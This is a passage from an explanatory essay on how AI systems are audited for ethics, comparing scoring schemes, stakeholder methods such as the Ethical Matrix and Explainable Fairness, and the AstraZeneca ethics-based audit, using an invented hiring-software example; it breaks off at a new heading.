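Floridi and Mökander, who concluded that metrics serve mainly to prompt deliberation, also helped to write a procedure that can end in a formal verdict. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) sets out how a company could show that a high-risk system conforms to the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. The proposal classed recruitment software as high-risk and let most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. A provider would then sign a declaration that its system conformed. For most breaches, the proposed fine was up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

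The company works through an internal protocol of 40 items, covering the system from first design to retirement. Each item requires a responsible person and supporting information. The protocol stays confidential, but the company produces two shorter documents from it: a datasheet for a public EU database and an optional scorecard for customers and others. The scorecard covers the system's purpose, the company's values, the data and who is responsible. Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a numerical risk score, but their description of the scorecard includes no formula for one.

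At the hiring company, the project manager would have to define performance criteria before anyone built the software. Later items check whether the model meets those criteria in training, in testing and in live use. Without criteria set in advance, a team under pressure to finish may look at the results and then decide what counts as success.

The company still chooses the criteria, so it can choose easy ones. Many items require only that a document exists, such as a description of the complaints process. The company could complete all 40 items and still reject carers unfairly if nobody had thought to include them in the criteria.

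Floridi and colleagues expect the protocol to prompt deliberation rather than replace it, and write that quantitative metrics alone are insufficient for assessing a system. Managers have to state openly where they traded one value against another, which requires some discussion. The same procedure can therefore produce both a declaration for the authorities and a debate among the staff. But the completed protocol may also serve as evidence in a legal dispute, which could make the staff less candid.

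### Criterion audits

A company's audit of itself gives outsiders little assurance. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) propose that external auditors check AI companies roughly as accountants check financial statements. In their "criterion audit", the auditor checks the company against a list of specific criteria. They show how to derive such a list from New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

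The hiring company's auditor might replace the question "Is the cutoff fair?" with three criteria:

- A named manager approved the cutoff and recorded the reason.
- The company tested how moving the cutoff by three points would change each group's selection rate.
- A recruiter reads every application within three points of the cutoff.

Two auditors with the same records should give the same three answers, but they are unlikely to agree if each has to decide what is fair. The criteria also draw attention to the cutoff itself. Brown and colleagues had earlier recommended much the same for tenant-screening software. They said an auditor should find out how the landlord justified the cutoff and whom a slight change would affect.

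Whoever wrote the criteria made the judgement about fairness in advance. The company could meet all three criteria with an unfair cutoff if the manager approved it for a bad reason and the recruiters seldom overruled the software. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* therefore offers assurance only about a company's ability to govern its algorithms. A pass would mean only that the company had met a stated baseline.

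The six authors include Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, and five of the six work for BABL AI, an audit firm. They have a commercial interest in such audits but also experience of performing them, and they are frank about the weaknesses. Financial auditing is a mature industry, but in AI auditing, Lam and colleagues write, robust guardrails against poor-quality work "are only starting to emerge". Until those exist, a pass from one auditor may be worth much less than a pass from another, even if both used the same criteria. The field is also getting more crowded. *capAI* mentions the start-up ORCAA and the non-governmental organisation ForHumanity among the developers of tools for checking claims about AI systems.

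### Counting decisions

The schemes so far score a system or the company behind it. In *Decisional value scores*, Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024) propose scoring each decision and combining the results. They chose decisions because decisions are where a system makes a difference and where somebody can correct it.

Suppose the standard is that every rejected applicant should receive an accurate reason. The auditor gives each rejection a score, a, which is 1 if it meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't. For N rejections there are four possible scores:

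- Individual score: the value of a for one rejection.
- Total score: a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N, the number of rejections that met the standard.
- Ratio score: the total divided by N.
- Average score: also the total divided by N, but with partial marks allowed, such as 0.5 for a vague reason.

Auditors can also total failures instead of successes, and ranking firms by that total rather than by a ratio can reverse their order. Suppose a small firm rejects 1,000 people and gives 900 an accurate reason, a ratio of 0.90, while a large firm rejects 100,000 and gives 95,000 an accurate reason, a ratio of 0.95. The large firm has the better ratio, but it leaves 5,000 people without an accurate reason, compared with 100 at the small firm. A buyer choosing software would probably want the ratio, while a regulator deciding which firm to investigate first might prefer the total.

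An auditor can apply the same scores to human recruiters, software, or recruiters who use software. Few other metrics allow such a direct comparison.

The hard part is deciding what counts as one decision. Suppose the software reaches each rejection in five steps, and the company can explain four of them. An auditor who counts each step as a decision will find 80 per cent of decisions transparent, while one who counts each rejection and requires an explanation for every step will find none. Waters and colleagues expect people to count differently for different purposes, but warn that comparing two systems is unlikely to mean anything unless the auditor counts both in the same way.

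They also acknowledge that people may never agree on what a concept such as transparency means, and that most such metrics are only proxies for a richer concept. A ratio also doesn't show whom the failures affect. For example, the 100 people whom the small firm left without an accurate reason could all be carers.

### Averages and minimums

Whichever scheme auditors use, they usually have to combine several scores into one result. The table compares the hiring software (product A) with two imaginary competitors.

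| Product | Accuracy | Privacy | Transparency | Non-discrimination | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A is as good as B and better than C by average score, but it is the worst of the three by lowest score.

An auditor could give discrimination more weight in the average, but if the pass mark is 3, A would fail only if discrimination counted for more than accuracy, privacy and transparency put together. Let w be discrimination's share of the total weight, with the other three values sharing the rest. A's weighted average is then 5 × (1 − w) + 1 × w, or 5 − 4w, which is below 3 only when w is greater than 0.5.

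Averaging also lets a company pass by improving whatever is cheapest to improve. Software with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 1 averages 2.5 and fails. If the company raises accuracy and privacy by one point each, the average becomes 3 and the software passes, although it discriminates as much as before.

The AI Ethics Impact Group considered the same two methods for combining the observations under each value. One is to average them, as schools do with grades, so a B in one mathematics test makes up for a D in another. The other is to take the minimum, as water quality ratings do, so a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is. The group recommended minimums because it regards every indicator as a necessary condition. For example, checking software for bias has no effect if the company does nothing about what it finds.

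Using the minimum score also has drawbacks. Software that scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 gets the same result as software that scores 1 on everything, so a buyer can't tell which is closer to being acceptable. A single mistake by the auditor can also decide the outcome. The group's sample table for transparency has 12 indicators. If a sound system has a 5 per cent chance of an undeserved low mark on each, independently of the others, its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. An auditor who uses minimums should therefore repeat the measurement before failing a system on one bad score.

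An auditor can combine the two methods by requiring a score of at least 3 on every value, then ranking the products that pass by their averages. Product A would fail, B would come first and C second. This keeps the protection against discrimination and rewards companies for exceeding the minimum. However, someone has to justify setting the minimum at 3.

### Cut-offs, context and incentives

Critics of verdicts can point out that no such defence will be exact. Software that scores 2.9 is hardly different from software that scores 3.0, but one fails and the other passes. Less visible cut-offs can matter even more. After Gender Shades, IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women. The August 2018 follow-up found 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only the guesses in which its program was at least 99 per cent confident, while the researchers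 counted every guess. With a limit of 5 per cent, IBM would have passed its own test and failed the researchers' test.

The best answer to this is a published rubric that states what the auditor counts, what each score requires and who chose the threshold, so that anyone can see the 99 per cent rule and object to it. Publishing the rubric doesn't make the threshold correct. Speed limits are also arbitrary to within a few miles an hour, and most drivers accept them because a known limit is better than letting everyone judge for themselves. But drivers largely agree on what a speed limit is for, whereas employers and applicants may disagree about what fairness requires, so an ethical threshold needs a fuller justification.

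An audit with a debatable standard is better than one with no standard. The German Marshall Fund warns that audits without clear standards give false assurance and can excuse the harm they were meant to reduce, which is one form of audit washing.

Another complaint is that a grade loses the context. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* argues that auditors should also ask how dependent an organisation would become on its vendor, who would benefit, and whether the organisation could manage without AI. Hiring software could treat every group of applicants equally and still leave the company unable to recruit anyone if the vendor doubled its price. Brown and colleagues also worry that technical assessments overlook power, and they prefer a written narrative to a bare grade. A reader could then learn that the hiring software scored 1 for non-discrimination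 because it marks down gaps in employment, which harms carers most, and the company would learn what to change.

An auditor's reasons help only the people who see them, and a company can advertise its grade without the explanation. Tech Policy Press suggests requiring a meaningful public summary, with a confidential annex for genuine trade secrets. That would at least stop companies from using trade secrets as an excuse to publish only the grade.

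The complaint that companies will stop at the minimum is harder to answer. The AI Ethics Impact Group accepts it and suggests adding a plus sign to the grade when enough indicators are above the minimum. This is a small reward, and demanding higher grades for riskier uses would probably do more, because a vendor that wanted to sell to hospitals as well as factories would have to aim for the hospitals' standard. Even then, the vendor could stop once it met that standard.

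A verdict can also do harm when it ignores what would replace the system. Floridi and colleagues warn that people may reject an AI system over bias even though it does better than humans on the same measure. If the hiring company withdraws its software after a "fail", recruiters will go back to reading the CVs themselves. An auditor could check whether applicants would be better off by scoring a sample of the recruiters' decisions by the same standard.

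## How can an audit prompt deliberation and show embedded values?

The recruiters could still make an exception for a particular applicant, even if they did worse than the software in that comparison. As Mökander and colleagues argue, with software the moral discussion has to move to its design and use. An auditor who wants to prompt that discussion has to decide who takes part, what they talk about and what happens to their conclusions.

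An AI system's design already contains values. Tech Policy Press describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs rather than their medical need. Because the health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected for support from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

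Choosing cost as the target favoured patients on whom hospitals had already spent more, even if nobody intended it. The two percentages show that priority, and the hospitals can then discuss who the extra care is for.

### Where the discussion takes place

In their follow-up article, Mökander and colleagues list 11 points at which an audit can inform a discussion, from a company's statement of values to the monitoring of a system's outputs. The table applies four of them to the hiring company.

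| Point | What people should discuss | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Performance criteria and incentives | What behaviour the company rewards | Recruiters earn bonuses for filling posts quickly, so few of them question a rejection |
| Consultation | How the system affects people | Rejected applicants can't tell whether a career break counted against them |
| Product development | Which trade-offs the designers made, and why | The designers let career breaks lower the score because this made predictions slightly more accurate |
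| Monitoring of outputs | Whether somebody steps in when results leave an agreed range | Women's shortlisting rate fell for three months and nobody received an alert |

A company's bonuses matter because it can correct its software and still pay people to ignore the problem. Mökander and colleagues want an independent auditor to report whether the company's incentives match its official values. The auditor needs only the bonus scheme and the published values for this, not a theory of ethics.

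The list gives an auditor places to start a discussion but doesn't explain how to run one. One way is to ask open-ended questions, as the auditors at AstraZeneca did. Other auditors give participants more structure.

### The Ethical Matrix

Ben Mepham of the University of Nottingham introduced the Ethical Matrix in 1994 for decisions about new technology in food and farming. It is a table with a row for each affected group and a column for each of three principles: wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. In *Ethical Matrix Manual*, Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues (2006) explain that the groups can include farm animals and wildlife, with people at the meeting speaking for them. The principles are prima facie, meaning that each one counts but a weightier one can override it in a particular case.

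Participants discuss how the new technology would change the present situation in each cell. They may score the changes from −2 to +2, but Mepham and colleagues call adding up the scores a serious misuse of the method. The scores are rough, some cells matter more than others, and the duty not to harm may be stronger than the duty to do good. Suppose a participant gives the hiring software +2 for the company's wellbeing, +1 for the recruiters' wellbeing and −2 for fairness to carers. The total is +1, yet the participant may reasonably reject the software. At the end, each participant considers all the cells and gives an overall judgement, such as qualified approval or firm rejection.

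Mepham and colleagues illustrate the method with bovine somatotrophin, a hormone that raises cows' milk yields by an average of 12 to 15 per cent. It also increases disease, and the product label lists 21 possible side effects. The United States licensed it in 1994, but the European Union extended a moratorium indefinitely in 1999. Mepham and colleagues put the evidence into one matrix and showed how each side could defend its decision. Supporters would emphasise farmers' freedom to innovate and the economic benefits, and say that vets could treat the diseases. Opponents would emphasise the cows' suffering and the consumers who could not tell which milk came from treated cows.

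This is a reconstruction, since neither government gave its reasons in ethical terms. It shows that people can fill in the same matrix and still reach opposite conclusions, but with a clearer idea of where they disagree. Here the two governments disagreed partly about facts, such as whether the milk was a health risk, and partly about how much an animal's suffering should count.

Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and the philosopher Hanna Gunn adapted the matrix for algorithms. O'Neil's audit firm, ORCAA, which has worked for the hiring-software company HireVue, uses this version. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, the firm's article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the procedure. The auditors explain the system in plain language to representatives of each group, then ask how it could fail or benefit them. The answers become the columns. The auditors colour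 each cell based on how likely the risk is, how many people it would harm and how badly. Red means grave harm or a breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow means some ethical worry, and green means the system serves the group's aims without raising worries.

A matrix for the hiring software might look like this:

| | The software rejects qualified people | Nobody explains a rejection | The software does the first sift |
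|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in general | Yellow: some lose a chance of a job | Yellow: they can't correct mistakes | Green: they get an answer sooner |
| Applicants who have been carers | Red: the software marks down career breaks | Yellow: they can't tell whether the break counted | Yellow: no person sees the reason for the break |
| Recruiters | Yellow: they miss good candidates | Yellow: they have to deal with complaints | Green: they read fewer CVs |

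These entries are invented, and a company that filled in the table without consulting stakeholders would miss the point of the exercise. ORCAA acknowledges that it also imagined the stakeholders' concerns in its sketch for Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that went offline in 2023 after giving harmful diet advice. A real matrix would require interviews.

The auditor could measure the problem in the red cell by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break and tracking the difference in scores over time. ORCAA holds that the auditor's job is to locate and measure problems, and that others have to solve them or decide not to use the system.

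The two versions of the matrix can miss different concerns. Mepham's version requires people to consider fairness for every group, even if no one at the meeting would have raised it. ORCAA's has a column for a concern only if somebody mentions it, but people don't have to classify a complaint about a form letter under "autonomy". An auditor could start with ORCAA's questions and then use Mepham's three principles to look for gaps.

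### Explainable Fairness

ORCAA's second method adds metrics and thresholds to the discussion. In *Explainable Fairness*, O'Neil (2022) starts from the idea that no group should fare better than another on average without a valid explanation. The auditor chooses an outcome, works out each person's group and compares the groups' results. If they differ, the company can argue that a legitimate factor explains the difference. The auditor then measures again, comparing only people who are alike on the factors everyone has agreed to accept.

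Suppose the hiring software shortlists 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, and the company says that men had more experience. The auditor divides the applicants accordingly:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more years' experience | 240 of 600 (40%) | 144 of 360 (40%) |
| Less than five years' experience | 60 of 400 (15%) | 96 of 640 (15%) |
| All applicants | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |

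Men and women with similar experience do equally well, so if experience is a legitimate factor, there is no gap left to explain. But participants can reject that factor if they think that anyone can learn the job in six months and that many of the women have less experience because they cared for relatives. The gap of six percentage points then remains. Both sides accept every figure in the table, so more data of the same kind would not settle their dispute.

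MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives a real example from US mortgage lending. Lenders treat credit scores as a legitimate factor because the scores measure creditworthiness. Black and Hispanic people have lower scores on average. But mortgage payments have long counted towards these scores, whereas rent payments began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. This favours homeowners, and decades of racist lending practices contributed to racial differences in home ownership. ORCAA says that whether credit scores can justify unequal refusal rates is a question of ethics and policy, not mathematics, and doesn't try to settle it.

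Next, somebody has to decide how large a remaining gap requires action. ORCAA helped Colorado implement a 2021 law against unfair discrimination by insurers. After consulting stakeholders, the state's insurance regulator drafted a rule that would let life insurers allow for the type of policy, the size of the death benefit, and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. An insurer would have to investigate further if approval rates for different races still differed by more than five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time. By the same standard, the hiring company would have to investigate its six-point gap if the participants rejected experience as a factor, but not if they accepted it.

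O'Neil also proposes a numerical test of whether a factor is legitimate. In one example, a car insurer wants to adjust for a score based on customers' credit. The auditor calculates two values of r², the share of the variation in one thing that another accounts for. The first measures how well the credit score predicts the insurer's losses relative to premiums, and the second measures how well race predicts the credit score. Dividing the first by the second shows how much useful information the score carries for each unit of information about race. If the values are 0.06 and 0.02, the ratio is 3.

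A factor counts as legitimate only if its ratio is above a first limit and race does not predict it beyond a second. A third limit applies to how well all the accepted factors together predict race. O'Neil leaves all three limits for a regulator to set. A weakness of the test is that a nearly useless factor can pass it. If a score explains only 1 per cent of the variation in losses, and race explains 0.1 per cent of the variation in the score, the ratio of the first figure to the second is still 10.

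The test also cannot replace judgement about particular factors. Jacob Appel noted on O'Neil's slides that insurers would probably insist on allowing for a car's value, and he thought regulators would have to agree even if that value was highly correlated with race. He suggested an exception for factors with a clear causal link to an insurer's expenses, but added that the problem still needed work. O'Neil and Appel wrote about the method again with Holli Sargeant in a law review article, *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (2024).

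A flowchart in *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a presentation of ORCAA's methods, ends in one of two boxes, "fair" or "unfair". Explainable Fairness combines the two views of what metrics are for. People first argue about which factors and limits to accept, and the measurements then produce a verdict. The word "fair" is too strong, because a "fair" verdict means only that no big difference remained, for the groups and outcomes somebody chose to examine, after allowing for the factors the participants accepted.

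### Expert teams and checklists

Z-Inspection, a procedure developed by Roberto Zicari and colleagues, uses a team from many disciplines. The members work through scenarios of how people use a system, identify conflicts between values, and relate these conflicts to the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI.

In one case, a team of philosophers, social scientists, policymakers and technical, legal and medical experts assessed software in Copenhagen that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but it also raised more false alarms. In a randomised trial, its alerts didn't significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests. A metric for detection alone would have made the software look like a success. The team could also discuss whether false alarms might harm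 other patients, and how far dispatchers should rely on an unexplained alert.

Few companies can assemble such a team for every product, and a checklist is cheaper. Michael Madaio and colleagues designed one for fairness with 48 people who worked on AI systems. They found that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and help employees who were already raising concerns. With a checklist, an engineer worried about carers no longer has to interrupt a meeting to raise the question, because it is already on the agenda.

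Whether an audit item prompts deliberation depends partly on its wording. A team can answer "Have you considered fairness?" with a tick, but "Which applicants does the cutoff put at a disadvantage, and why did you accept that?" requires an answer that somebody can dispute. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026), a podcast episode, O'Neil explains why auditing can't be reduced to a checklist and where it can create a false sense of security. Mepham and colleagues similarly warn that their matrix is of little value to people who treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

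### Using numbers without a pass mark

Measurements can also narrow the options without determining which one to choose. Suppose the vendor offers the hiring company three versions of its software. Accuracy here is the share of applicants the software classifies correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.75 |

C is worse than B on both accuracy and the impact ratio, so anyone who cares only about those two measures can drop it. B "dominates" C, meaning it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier. Here the frontier consists of A and B, and choosing between them means giving up some accuracy for a better impact ratio, or the reverse.

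An auditor can describe this trade-off in terms that managers and applicants understand. For every 1,000 applicants, B makes 30 more mistakes than A. If both models shortlist 30 per cent of men, A shortlists 18 per cent of women and B shortlists 24 per cent, which is 60 more out of every 1,000 women. Whether those 60 places are worth 30 extra mistakes is a moral question. The answer may depend on who suffers from the mistakes and on whether the lower rate for women reflects real differences in qualifications.

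Even if the company used a formula to choose, whoever set the weights would still be making the moral decision. Let w be the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on the impact ratio. A then scores 0.60 + 0.30w and B scores 0.80 + 0.07w, so A wins only if w is above about 0.87. Setting a minimum impact ratio is also a moral decision. A minimum of 0.8 leaves only B, while a minimum of 0.7 leaves B and C and makes B the obvious choice. With no minimum, A remains an option.

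The frontier also depends on what the auditor measures. If only C gave applicants a reason for each rejection, and the auditor added a column for explanations, B would no longer dominate C. The case against C may also be weaker than it looks. If the auditor tested B and C on separate samples of 1,000 applicants and the two models were equally accurate, chance would still produce a gap of at least two percentage points about one time in five.

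A more systematic way to prepare such a choice uses "key ethics indicators", which are measurable statements of what a particular system ought to achieve. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) describes it as a six-step procedure whose main purpose is to give people a stronger basis for making trade-offs and to bring in a broader set of ethical goals. At the hiring company, the steps might be:

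1. Define ethical success, including benefits, harms and any rights at stake. The company might want good hires, equal chances for carers and respect for applicants' privacy.
2. Identify the inequalities behind different outcomes, and decide which of them should affect hiring. Skill may be acceptable, while the ability to afford an unpaid internship may not.
3. Look for biases that entered while people built the software, such as training data from a workforce with few carers.
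4. Choose remedies, which need not be technical. The company could advertise its jobs more widely.
5. Turn the goals into indicators, such as how long new employees stay, then build several models and calculate the trade-offs between them.
6. Choose a model and justify the choice.

The auditor's table of models A, B and C belongs to the fifth step. The first four steps stop the company from comparing models on whatever is easy to measure. In the last step, the choice depends on the priorities of whoever makes it, so the head of recruitment could still choose A after a careful procedure.

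Ethical theory might make the last step less personal. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* also considers judging the options from several ethical perspectives and accepting only the conclusions they share. This resolves some trade-offs but not others, because the perspectives sometimes support different choices. In the example, all of them might rule out C, but some might support A and others B.

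### The values a language model expresses

Auditors can read the priorities of a simple scoring tool from its results. A language model that answers questions from thousands of recruiters is harder to summarise, because its values may appear in the advice it gives. Chun and Elkins looked for such values with 14 invented dilemmas, while Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied real conversations.

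The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used a language model to extract the values that the company's Claude models expressed in hundreds of thousands of conversations, with measures to protect users' privacy. They defined a value as any normative consideration that a response stated or demonstrated, and arranged the 3,307 they found in a hierarchy. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while others depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events.

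Those models are now old, so the method is more useful than the counts. The hiring company could apply the method to an assistant that helps recruiters assess CVs. Suppose in 1,000 conversations about career breaks, the assistant's responses express concern for reliability 600 times and concern for fairness to carers 50 times. No threshold makes this result a fail, but managers who believed they had bought a neutral tool would have to decide whether they wanted one that raised reliability so much more often than fairness to carers.

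An auditor has to compare similar conversations, because the mix of topics affects how often a value appears. An assistant might mention privacy in 80 per cent of conversations about health and 5 per cent of all others. If health accounts for 10 per cent of its conversations, privacy appears in 12.5 per cent overall. If health's share grows to 30 per cent, the figure rises to 27.5 per cent, although the assistant has not changed. Users also influence the result in each conversation, since a recruiter who asks about fairness will probably get an answer about fairness.

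The labels are another source of error, because the model that extracts the values may share some blind spots with the model under study. Huang and colleagues were also studying a product of their own company, Anthropic, and only Anthropic has access to so many of these conversations. Above all, the method records only what a model expresses, so the auditor still has to test how the assistant ranks applicants.

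### Objections to deliberation

The people with the most at stake are often absent from the deliberation. The hiring company can easily bring together its engineers and recruiters, but not the applicants it has rejected. Mepham and colleagues ask participants to put themselves in the shoes of each group in turn. That is better than nothing, though a recruiter may be quite wrong about what a carer would say. ORCAA accepts that no one can find representatives for every perspective, and treats the matrix as a document to revise when new concerns emerge.

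*Beyond Bias Detection* argues for involving citizens in evaluating public-sector AI because they know their communities' needs and may have expectations of fairness that experts miss. Their participation can also make institutions more legitimate. However, the paper notes that researchers know little about how non-experts can audit. A company has at least one practical advantage, since it has the addresses of everyone it rejected and could invite some of them to a paid one-day workshop.

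People who attend a workshop may still go unheard. Participants in Ethical Matrix workshops complained that very vocal people could override others and that the method gave equal time to subjects of unequal importance. Mepham and colleagues recommend anonymous forms at the end, which let quieter participants record their own judgement. The organisers should also send everyone a draft of the report so that people can check how it represents what they said. Mepham and colleagues advise starting preparations three months before a workshop that lasts a day or two.

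A second objection is that no one may have to act on the deliberation. One workshop participant asked, "how do we get to a decision point?" Mökander and colleagues state that an audit gives decision-makers no instructions for acting on what they learn. In their follow-up article, they concede that power imbalances may prevent a company from correcting the flaws an audit reveals. There is also little evidence so far that tools for putting AI ethics into practice change how organisations govern their systems.

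A duty to respond would help. It would be weaker than a penalty but considerably stronger than a workshop with no follow-up. For each red cell in the matrix, the company could name a manager who had to either fix the problem within 60 days or publish a reason for leaving it. The next auditor could then check whether that reason was true.

Outside enforcement is stronger still. *Algorithm Audits* cites a settlement between the US government and Meta over the unequal display of housing advertisements by race and gender. The settlement's metrics compare the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who saw it, using "earth mover distance", which measures how much of one distribution has to move to match the other. If half the eligible audience are women but only 40 per cent of the actual audience are, one tenth of the audience would have to shift from men to women. The targets became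 stricter over time, and an independent monitor checked the results. People had to discuss what counted as equal display before they could set those targets, but the settlement bound Meta to meet them.

The third objection is that the company chooses the principles, so it can steer the discussion before anyone else joins it. Mökander and colleagues answer with the theory of public reason, which holds that people with power over others owe them reasons they can scrutinise. People should be able to hold those who use automated systems to make decisions about them to account, as citizens can with a government. A company that has to publish its principles and defend its trade-offs will find it harder to pick whatever suits it. The comparison with government is imperfect, however, because citizens can vote a government out, while job applicants can't remove a company's head of recruitment.

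Mökander and colleagues therefore propose an independent body to approve auditing procedures, and fines for companies that publish misleading information about their systems. They compare this to food labelling, where a producer may sell food with or without meat but may not mislabel it. The fines would punish a company for misdescribing its software but not for having poor principles, so a company that openly cared only about fast hiring would not be fined for that.

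To deal with that case, someone outside the company has to decide at least some of the principles. Mökander and colleagues want regulators to give guidance on how to prioritise conflicting values and definitions of fairness, while leaving companies free to make trade-offs they can justify within the law. For instance, a regulator could advise against hiring software that marks applicants down for time spent caring for relatives. The company and its applicants could still debate where to set the cutoff, but a manager who wanted to penalise carers would have to explain why the company was ignoring the regulator's advice.

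## What happened when AstraZeneca was audited?

The drug company AstraZeneca chose its own ethical principles, then hired an outside firm to find out how far its staff had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi followed the process from inside the company and came to think that metrics should mainly prompt deliberation. Mökander later wrote in his doctoral thesis that he knew of no earlier study in which an independent researcher had observed a company before, during and after an ethics-based audit.

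AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees and used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by severity. In November 2020 its board published five principles, and a compliance document then broke each one down into more specific commitments. The table gives one commitment for each principle. The last two columns show what an auditor could learn about that commitment with and without examining the AI systems.

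| Principle | One of the commitments | What interviews and documents can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and secure | Use data only in ways compatible with its intended use | Whether a project recorded the intended use | Whether a model reveals patients' data |
| Explainable and transparent | Document algorithms and make decisions explainable | Whether the documents exist | Whether an explanation matches what the model does |
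| Fair | Treat people fairly in design, process and outcomes | Whether the team discussed who might lose out | Whether outcomes differ between groups |
| Accountable | Match the level of governance to the risk | Whether somebody assigned a risk level | Whether the system fails more often than the team assumed |
| Human-centric and socially beneficial | Have people oversee the system | Who has the authority to overrule it | Whether they overrule it when it is wrong |

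The company also created an online "playbook" for developers, a board to review high-risk uses of AI and an internal advice service. Each business area could make its own arrangements as long as these were consistent with the principles.

### Inside the audit

Mökander and Floridi observed AstraZeneca from November 2020 to December 2021. They joined weekly meetings, all online, and read working documents. They also interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each, some more than once, and found further interviewees through earlier ones. They took notes instead of recording to keep people at ease, so there are no transcripts to check.

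The auditor was a leading professional services firm, which the researchers had agreed not to name. In the last quarter of 2021, its staff reviewed AstraZeneca's overall governance and looked in depth at selected projects that built or used AI. They interviewed decision-makers and read samples of documents. They did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs, which surprised some employees. One complained that the discussion covered only basic assumptions and paperwork, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

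Mökander and Floridi defend the approach as a way for the auditor and the company to improve the company's procedures together. They write that the most obvious purpose of the audit was to assess how far AstraZeneca had adopted its principles, but their study doesn't report what the auditors concluded about that. Outsiders can learn only what the audit was like for the people involved. The auditing firm also kept its procedure secret, which Mökander's thesis gives as an example of the tension between transparency and intellectual property.

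### What counts as AI?

Before anyone could audit AstraZeneca's AI, people had to agree on what counted as AI. Internal auditors wanted a broad definition so that they would not miss any risks. Some managers and statisticians feared that a broad definition would add bureaucracy to methods they had used safely for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," said one manager, whose team did large-scale analysis with standard statistical techniques. The company held "countless meetings" on the question, according to Mökander, Sheth and colleagues in *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (2022), a companion article written with three AstraZeneca employees.

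AstraZeneca used examples instead of a precise definition to settle when the principles apply. They don't apply when a researcher runs a statistical test while analysing data, but they do when an automated test helps decide which group of a clinical trial a patient joins. The mathematics could be the same in both cases, but in the second the result affects what happens to a patient. The company then classed each system as low, medium or high risk, based on the harm it could do and how far it acted without human judgement.

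This was practical for a developer with one project to classify, but it left the company without a full list of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to identify projects to examine. If a company has 200 AI projects and 20 of them have a serious problem, a random sample of ten would include at least one of those 20 about two times in three. If managers choose the ten, nobody can calculate that chance, and it could be close to zero. Mökander and Floridi don't suggest that anyone hid a bad project, but without a random sample, an auditor can't say much about the projects they didn't examine.

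### Different risks, and data that nobody could inspect

Employees also disagreed about what a risk was. Researchers, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients. Some colleagues with a background in data protection thought first of privacy breaches when they heard "AI ethics". Sales staff thought of money and contracts. A sales manager and a researcher could therefore both call a system "low risk" and mean different things, which matters when the risk level determines how much scrutiny a system gets.

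Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same procedures across the company for compliance assurance and adapting risk assurance to each business area. In the companion article, Mökander and colleagues instead warn that a multinational can't always audit all its parts against the same standards, because laws differ. They favour harmonised risk audits that let local managers justify their choices. The two recommendations are compatible if the company's own principles apply everywhere and only the legal requirements vary. But a manager who read both articles might reasonably ask which part of the audit to standardise.

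Systems from suppliers and research partners were harder to audit. The compliance document called for robust and inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned their data. For systems trained elsewhere, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how this had been done. "I have tried to get access to the same data but without success," one participant said in an audit meeting, and referred the auditors to the external partner.

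Discussion inside AstraZeneca could not supply that information. Mökander and Floridi also point out that if a company applies strict rules only to systems it builds itself, managers have a reason to outsource the questionable ones. They recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing procedures and contracts. The right to inspect training data, for example, is much easier to obtain before signing a contract than during a later audit.

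### Preparing for the audit

Some of the audit's effects came before the auditors arrived. With a deadline approaching, managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up procedures so that they would have something to show. Publishing the principles had not been enough to prompt this. Writing them had taken more than six months and spreading them through the company another year, and even during the audit some parts of the organisation had not heard of the compliance document.

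Several interviewees worried that the audit was becoming an end in itself. One felt the need to remind the team that they were doing this work "to do the right thing", not because of the audit. The worry is reasonable, since a team may produce documents for an inspector and then return to its old habits. Mökander and Floridi stopped observing soon after the audit, so they couldn't see which new habits lasted.

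The audit could also serve the interests of people within the company. Mökander and Floridi note that a new governance programme can bring a department more money and a wider remit. AstraZeneca's sustainability team, for example, led the writing of the principles, and the business areas later took over responsibility for applying them.

### What it cost

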